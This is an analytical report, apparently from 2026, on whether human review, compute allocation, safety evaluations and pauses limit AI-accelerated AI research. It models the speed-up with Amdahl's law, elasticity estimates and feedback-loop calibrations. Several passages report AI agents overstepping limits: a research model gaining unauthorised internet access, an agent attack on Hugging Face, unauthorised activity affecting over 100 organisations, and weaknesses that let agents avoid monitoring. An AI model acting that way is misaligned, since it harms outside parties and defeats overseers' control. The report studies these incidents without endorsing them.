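With 100 submissions a day, getting a change through review takes 24 minutes. With 115 it takes about an hour and a half, and with 119 a whole working day, so review slows down a lot even before submissions reach the team's limit of 120 a day. With 200 the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows by 80 changes every working day. After four weeks the team would have 1,600 unread changes, more than 13 days of work.

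Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reviewing code would now need six hours to read all of it at the same speed.

### How one company kept up

The best record of what happens next is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so its gains are probably closer to an upper bound than to the average.

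The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of this, since a stricter comparison that removes effects shared by everyone in the same month gives a 1.46-fold increase. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting pull requests, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

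Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Over the same period, the number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number reviewed by people more than doubled, from about 89 to 211, and the number with no human review grew ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

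Human reviewers also commented less often, even as pull requests grew larger. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around 50%. Meanwhile, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

None of this caused an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, since developers only undo a change when they notice a problem. Still, the company seems to have had humans review every change mostly out of preference, and it gave up much of that review within ten months.

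A laboratory may have more reason to keep people involved. OpenAI's engineers found it easy to ignore a bug that only occasionally crashed the GPT-4.5 training run, and a bug that only made the model slightly worse would be even harder to notice. A mistake in the software that monitors agents could also hide later mistakes.

### Why AI reviewers haven't solved the problem

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed another 2,590 at a much larger software company in July and August 2026. Since AI-written code arrived, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Only 9% of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond, but the gap between 56% and 22% is large.

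Most respondents already used AI to help them review, and most said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to use AI, so the tools probably don't cause the difficulty, though they don't remove it either.

One reason is that the remaining human work is harder. Sixty percent said pull requests were too large more often than before, and 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change. The reviewer then has to work out what the author, or the author's agent, was trying to do. One interviewee used to read reliable colleagues' work quickly, but now checks every change as if an intern had written it. Reviewers also spend more of their effort on design and intent, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing research directions.

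Some developers want to keep reviewing changes themselves even if AI can do it, because reviewing is how they find out what is happening in their own product. A better AI reviewer wouldn't give them that understanding. Newman and colleagues recommend moving work back to the author of a change, for example by requiring several rounds of AI review and correction before anyone asks a colleague to read it. This keeps human approval but makes it quicker.

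Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, if it had reviewed every change. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition.

But the test is weak evidence about whether the AI could replace people, because it covered only bugs that had already reached users. Suppose engineers catch 80 of every 100 bugs, and the AI would catch a third of the other 20. Together they would catch about 87. On its own, the AI might catch anywhere from about 7 to 87, depending on how many of the engineers' 80 it would also find. Its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms, since somebody has to investigate them.

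Companies and software projects disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues mention StrongDM, whose instructions to agents forbid human code review, and they count OpenAI among the companies building software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, and Debian, an operating system project, require a person to review every pull request.

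### Who gets the chips

Lambert argues on Interconnects that people will keep deciding who gets expensive compute. A lab never has enough compute for every project, so there will always be politics over which ones to back, and research leaders will oversee both the researchers and the AI systems. He thinks better models will never remove this friction, though he adds that "it isn't a substantial friction".

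Lambert says that AI-driven improvements so far have mostly been local ones that use less than $1 million of resources a day. OpenAI plans to spend an average of about $137 million a day on compute in 2026, so a $1 million-a-day project would use less than 1% of that budget. Lambert doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars of compute for AI to run experiments from start to finish without people.

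A laboratory could let agents spend within a budget, much as investment funds already let software place large trades within limits that people set. Human control might then add very little delay. If a leader must approve a six-week training run and takes two days to do so, the work takes about 5% longer. But if agents have to run 50 one-day experiments in sequence and wait half a day for permission each time, the work takes 50% longer. A laboratory can avoid most of that delay by approving the 50 experiments together.

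### Judging safety tests

Someone also has to decide whether a model's safety tests are good enough. Laboratory staff have usually done this, with some outside help. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a METR team this kind of access by 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether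 it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

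Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with staff are important because they help assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

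Four months is a long time when laboratories release leading models about twice a year. But evaluators can work while a model trains, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluation delays the next model only if the company waits for the findings before continuing.

### How long a pause takes

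In September 2026, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

People decided to stop and judged when it was safe to restart, but AI did part of the work in between. OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The company then patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring. Finding those flaws might have taken longer without the agents.

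An 11-day pause would add about 6% to the 194-day project in the earlier example, but almost 40% to four weeks of reinforcement learning on an existing model. If the chips accounting for a fifth of OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year had sat idle during those 11 days, the company would have wasted about $300 million. It could presumably have used many of them for something else, such as serving customers, so the true cost may have been much lower.

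OpenAI accepted that delay after something had gone wrong. If a laboratory instead planned a pause before every large step, each pause could be shorter because staff would know what to check, or longer if nobody had agreed what evidence would be enough to continue.

### Binding and voluntary duties

Most of the promises that keep people involved are voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, audits and outside evaluations. The president called this "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

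CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by that date. The auditor and the committee would check a company's overall controls, so the company could still let AI approve individual code changes and experiments.

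The evaluator programmes are also voluntary, so an outside evaluator can do little if a company interprets its own pledge narrowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly meets its commitments under the accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord without mentioning the promise, and he hopes the company will treat the pilot as a step towards fuller access.

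New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under duties like these, someone has to take responsibility for a plan, but a person doesn't have to approve every step in building a model.

Companies also have to worry about lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even where no rule requires human approval, a company in court would probably rather show that a named person had weighed the risks than that an AI had approved its own successor.

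### Whether people will keep these decisions

Cost and competition push companies to delegate review to AI. In April 2026 the customer-support company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, which would pay for less than six hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. If AI review is even moderately good, paying people to read every change soon looks expensive. A laboratory that insists on human review will also move more slowly than a competitor that doesn't, unless the competitor's unread changes cause enough problems to cancel out the time saved.

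OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't checked the fixes. More incidents would strengthen the case for human review and make it harder for a laboratory to explain why it didn't have any.

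These pressures will probably affect some decisions more than others. A laboratory makes a huge number of code changes and can undo most of them, so delegating their approval saves a lot of time and usually risks little. It decides whether to release a leading model only a few times a year and can't easily reverse that decision. A few days of human thought are a small delay by comparison, so people are likely to keep making that decision for much longer. Experiments fall in between, and laboratories will probably give agents larger budgets for them as they come to trust the agents.

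People may also keep the formal power to decide but stop using much judgement. The silent approvals at the customer-support company may already be an example. An executive could approve a release after reading an AI's two-page summary of 10,000 test results. That would take an afternoon and hardly slow the laboratory down, but the decision would depend almost entirely on whether the AI had picked the right results to include.

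## How much the remaining human tasks limit the speed-up

If people must still do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, a project can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. When people keep a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast, the total speed-up is

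1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 10 of which are spent on tasks that only people can do. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 9 days, so the whole project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days, and the project goes 9.2 times as fast.

| Human share | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
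|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 34 times | 50 times |

Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up if humans still do some of the work. With a human share of 10%, going from 100 to 1,000 times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9 times. Keeping AI at 100 times as fast and cutting the human share to 2% would raise it to 34 times.

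Nobody knows how much of the work at a frontier laboratory still needs humans. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates for knowledge work come from studies of how people currently spend their time, not of the minimum human time the work requires. A researcher who spends a fifth of the week reading agents' output may be doing so because the work requires it, or because nobody has tried doing without it.

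The share of work that needs people may also stay the same as projects get bigger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as many small decisions, and people have to help with the ones that the agent's existing knowledge doesn't cover. If 5% of decisions fall outside that knowledge, people have to help with 50 decisions in a project of 1,000 and 500 in a project of 10,000. A better agent could lower the 5%, but running more agents wouldn't.

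### When Amdahl's law misleads

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises AI 2027, a forecast in which AI eventually makes AI research hundreds or thousands of times as fast. The essay argues that this would require AI to speed up almost every part of the work, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. A related discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives the example of 200 research activities, where AI is far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and no real help with the last 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

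But an AI that is no better than a person at those 10 activities may still be faster. If it does them 30 times as fast, the limit on the speed-up rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. The essay's author later agreed that the objection rested mostly on a misunderstanding, because the forecast's AI researcher was meant to match the best people at nearly everything. So the law is an obstacle mainly for tasks that only people can do and for time spent waiting on computers, and much less for tasks where AI is merely as good as a person.

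Better decisions can also make up for slow work. Suppose researchers spend half their time setting up experiments, and AI doesn't speed that up at all. Amdahl's law would then limit the overall speed-up to a factor of two. But if AI chose experiments from which the laboratory learned three times as much, research would progress three times as fast even if no task took less time. AI 2027 makes a similar argument. The essay replies that research involves too many different activities for a gain in one to make up for delays in all the others, and that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to carry them out. The tests of research taste support the second point.

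A laboratory can also reduce the delay by changing its process. Amdahl's law adds up steps that happen one after another, so it overstates the delay if people can do their part during a training run. Ten days of human work during a 145-day run may add nothing to the schedule. Managers can approve experiments in batches or drop a human step, as the customer-support company did with much of its code review.

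Most importantly, the human share can fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a mix of tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. In the model, better technology makes AI research labour cheaper and shrinks the human-only share. If each doubling of the technology level halved a share that started at 10%, three doublings would leave 1.25%, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 10-fold to 80-fold. Nobody has measured how fast the share falls. The model also leaves out compute limits, which could remain even after no task needed a human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

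### How well AI labour makes up for other inputs

Amdahl's law is too rigid to describe a laboratory that has plenty of AI labour but few chips, because some of that labour can go into using the chips better. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, it is the percentage by which laboratories increase their chips per employee when chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff. The higher the elasticity, the more easily the inputs replace each other. When it is near zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

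A common formula for output Y from two inputs, K and L, assumes that this elasticity is constant (CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With equal weights it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Here L is cognitive labour, the thinking and planning that people or AI do, and K is an input that stays fixed, such as compute. The table shows how much faster research would go with more cognitive labour.

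| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a human share of 50%, so a hundredfold increase in labour only doubles the speed. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase makes research 30 times as fast. Forecasters who agree about how much labour AI will supply can therefore disagree by a factor of 15 about the speed-up.

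Kwa (2026) uses a version of this formula to work out how far the rest of a researcher's job limits the gain from faster coding. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. His version lets researchers move the hours they save on coding to other work. If that other work were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding would at most double both their output and the amount of code they had a use for.

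Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work were 0.3, AI would have had to make coding 114 times as fast, and people would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Above 0.5, his estimate of the overall gain hardly depends on the elasticity and stays close to the square root of 8, about 2.8.

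This argument depends on the extra code being worth having. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a figure in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also have agents write things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project. Kwa says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

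### Two conflicting estimates for compute

In other industries, economists usually find that labour and capital equipment don't replace each other very well. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, if the same were true of AI research, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour but a fixed stock of chips would improve its software at most about 2 to 100 times as fast as today. An elasticity of substitution of 0.7, one estimate for American manufacturing, implies a limit of about 6 times.

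Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than these studies suggest. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about what happens when labour grows a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing everyone at a company with people as good as its best researcher would speed up progress sixfold. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments of the same kind on its existing chips, so the number of experiments isn't really fixed.

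Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. A thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of about 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, so the difference matters quite early, although Forethought considers it fairly unimportant at first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the laboratories' choices. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. They checked how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

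Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58. In the equal-weight formula, that means a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour makes research about 35 times as fast on the same chips.

For their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. If a laboratory's research compute doubles but its largest models also take twice as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

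The two results differ because a given amount of computation has become much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which result is right, and their data aren't good enough to tell. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of their wage figures are pieced together from sources such as job adverts. The weakest figure is research compute, which they assumed was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so their second estimate could be badly wrong.

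Other evidence also counts against an elasticity near zero. Forethought argues that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so laboratories can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But some methods work only in large models. The elasticity may well be high for some kinds of research and close to zero for others.

### From faster staff to faster progress

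Even if AI makes a laboratory's staff several times as productive, the models won't improve at the same multiple. Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumes an elasticity of about 1 and gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

research speed-up = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experimental compute)^0.45

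If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which don't benefit from faster staff. The overall speed-up is then

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought the speed-up for Anthropic's staff was probably closer to 1.55 times than to 4 times. A 1.55-times speed-up would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

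The formula helps explain the gap between the 12-fold speed-up that some Anthropic employees reported in October and METR's estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast. If the 12-fold speed-up were real, the formula would give an overall speed-up of about 2.9. With a labour weight of 0.3, which Greenblatt also considers somewhat plausible, instead of 0.55, the result would be 1.7. So limited compute alone could account for most of the gap, although the employees may also have overestimated their gains.

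### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

These calculations leave out how each generation of AI helps build the next. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI adds to research effort, the combined input of people, AI agents and experimental compute. More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which makes AI more capable without any more training compute, and the improved AI adds to research effort in turn.

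The strength of the whole loop is the product of its three links:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The first of these is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. If human labour and training compute stop growing, progress keeps speeding up when the product is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

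Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. They estimate how efficiency affects capability from the historical relationship between training compute and ECI, assuming that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as a gain in compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) has added about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5.

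The remaining link is the effect of capability on research effort. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A 15% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds another ECI point and raises research effort again.

To see whether AI gives that much help, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. The company's best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

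4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is about 9% per point, less than the 15% needed. At 15% per point, 16 points would have multiplied research effort by about nine.

At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. If a laboratory gains one ECI point from outside, say by buying more chips, the feedback eventually adds 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, and so on. Because each addition is smaller than the last, the total gain levels off at about 2.3 points, including the original point.

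### What the 9% and the 15% depend on

Cunningham and colleagues expect the fourfold figure to be too high. It also covers only what people produce, which is one part of research effort. If limited compute reduces a fourfold gain to 2.15-fold, as in Greenblatt's formula, the gain per point is only about 5%. The calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold gain would be 7% per point.

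But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points increased research effort by only 30% in total, and the next eight brought the overall increase to fourfold. The average would still be 9% per point, but the later points would each have added 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the response is probably increasing. The code figures Kwa cites also suggest this, with merged code per person at Anthropic rising from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026.

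The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in pre-training alone, while estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, below even the 9% estimate. If efficiency tripled each year but effort grew fivefold, the threshold would be about 22%. Fivefold growth in effort is quite possible now, because OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

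| Assumption changed | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Limited compute reduces the fourfold gain to 2.15-fold | 5% | 15% |
| Most of the gain came in the last eight points | 15% recently | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year | 9% | 7% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 9% | 22% |

The assumption that efficiency and compute have the same effect may also be wrong. Past algorithmic improvements have mostly helped large training runs, so an AI that found many of them might not have enough compute to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which capability rises with better algorithms until they match the available compute, then stops rising. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. An AI with a fixed number of chips might avoid this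 limit by looking for methods that work well on small runs.

With so much uncertainty, the result is weak evidence that acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining, and it is little help in predicting how long that will last. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

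Progress can still be fast when the loop strength is below 1, because the other inputs are still growing. In Kwa's example, a laboratory's compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. With Greenblatt's weights, research would go about five times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger model but leave it out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly.

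Even with a feedback strength above 1, progress takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the generation time, which is how long the feedback takes to go round the loop. For capability to shoot up towards infinity at a particular date, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, which can't happen while each generation needs weeks or months of training. Growth can still be faster than exponential without the generation time shrinking in this way.

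### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model building much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one component until another limits progress.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so training is about 1.8 times as efficient overall. A further tenfold improvement only reduces the total to 50.5. Amdahl's law applies here to compute, as it did to working days. The feedback loop of AI improving AI might at first be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but it weakens as the improved process accounts for less of the compute.

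A spurt can also end because a component has little room left to improve. If chip software already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much more room to improve.

How long a spurt lasts depends on whether AI can move on to the next component in time. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than in designing new network architectures. If they are right, a laboratory could make its models much cheaper to run within a few months while still developing new architectures at about the old pace. The spurt would then continue only if AI also got better at designing architectures, or if the savings freed enough chips for people to test more of their own designs.

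## How sudden a capability jump could be

A growth spurt might produce one unusually good model and then fade. It might also lead to a capability jump, in which AI systems improve as much in months as they would have in years on the earlier trend. People have disagreed since the 1960s about how likely such a jump is, and much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about human labour.

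### The dispute since 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In a widely quoted passage, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, people would never need to invent anything again. Good assumed that the machine would take over all of the design work, but the passage leaves out who would make and assemble the parts.

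In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how sudden a jump could be. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that went from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. The jump would begin once people gave the AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", a 2008 phrase quoted by Interconnects, and the AI would not need their help after that.

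Hanson thought progress came from many small improvements made by different people and firms, so no single project was likely to outpace all the others. He did expect the world economy to eventually double in a month or less, but only once machines could replace human workers across the economy instead of assisting them. In a later paper, Yudkowsky treated the return on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem, and economists are now trying to measure something very similar.

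The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone built an AI that was excellent at improving AI, people would build and use one that was mediocre at it. Human labour would therefore become less important gradually, and progress would speed up before the last people stopped contributing. He called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling within four years before it first doubled within one. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth so far.

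So far, events have mostly followed Christiano's gradual path. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code long before it could run a laboratory. But a sudden jump could still come later, and Yudkowsky's question of how far an AI could get with the chips it already has remains open.

### Software, clusters and data

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or produces more chips. The software loop doesn't require a factory or a building site, so it could go much faster than the other two. A laboratory's next step may also need expert data, which takes people but very little construction.

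The table gives an illustrative timeline for each situation, assuming that AI does the coding and analysis almost instantly.

| What the next step needs | Before training | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing chips | 1 month of experiments | 1 month | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| A larger cluster | 16 months of construction | 6 months | 0.5 months | 22.5 months |
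| New expert data | 4.5 months of finding experts, writing tasks and checking them | 1 month | 0.5 months | 6 months |

In the software case, the laboratory trains an existing model further with a better method. In the cluster case, it starts from bare land, builds about as fast as Crusoe and xAI have, and then trains a large new model. In the data case, recruiting 100 experts takes a month, the experts write 5,000 tasks over the next two and a half months, and checks take another month.

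Construction workers make a big difference only in the cluster case. Suppose their work limits progress for 10 of the 16 months, and the developer finds enough extra workers to halve those 10 months. The total falls from 22.5 months to 17.5. Better AI researchers wouldn't shorten it at all, since they could run their experiments on the old chips during construction. In the software case, extra construction workers would have nothing to do. Even if every technician stopped working, a cluster losing 0.1% of its chips a day would lose only about 7% of them in two and a half months.

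In the data case, ten times as many experts would cut the writing to about a week, but recruitment and checking would still take two months. The total would be just under four months.

A larger cluster would delay a jump by less than 22 months if the laboratory ordered it long before AI took over the research. If construction has three months left at that point, the total delay is 9.5 months. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted something like this for 2026, because laboratories were about to open data centres much larger than any before them just as they started using automated researchers. The jump could look sudden to anyone who hadn't followed the construction. But it would happen only once, and the laboratory would then have to wait for its next cluster, which it might not get. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre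 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The gap between the cases widens with successive steps. Suppose each software step makes experiments and training four times as efficient, and the laboratory uses a factor of two of this gain to train a better model and the other factor of two to finish sooner. Four steps would then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, less than six months in total. Four new clusters, each started after the previous model was finished, would take seven and a half years.

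By the fourth software step, two weeks of testing make up two-thirds of the time. More importantly, the example assumes that AI can keep finding fourfold gains on the same chips.

### Whether better algorithms need larger runs

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. If an old method needs compute C and a new one gets the same result with C/f, the gain is f. Most estimates treat f as a fixed number for each method, but Gundlach and colleagues let it change with C.

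Most of the methods tested gave less than a twofold gain, and newer refinements to the transformer seemed to help about equally at every size. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains come to 21.7-fold, but using all the methods at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain. An agent that finds 20 small improvements may therefore gain much less than their product.

The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. The gain was 7.9-fold for a fairly weak model and 29-fold for a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical leading model from 2023, the switch to an early transformer was worth 352-fold. A new rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training text added another 3.7-fold, and this gain also depended on scale. Everything else came to only 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the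 two large ones make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress produced a gain of only about 20-fold in a run of 10¹⁶ operations, about a million times smaller than the 2023 example. So, on average, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain from the same discoveries by about 2.3.

This matters for the software case because growing clusters may have produced part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a method that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% trend came from adding chips, so projecting it onto a laboratory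 with a fixed number of chips would overstate the laboratory's progress.

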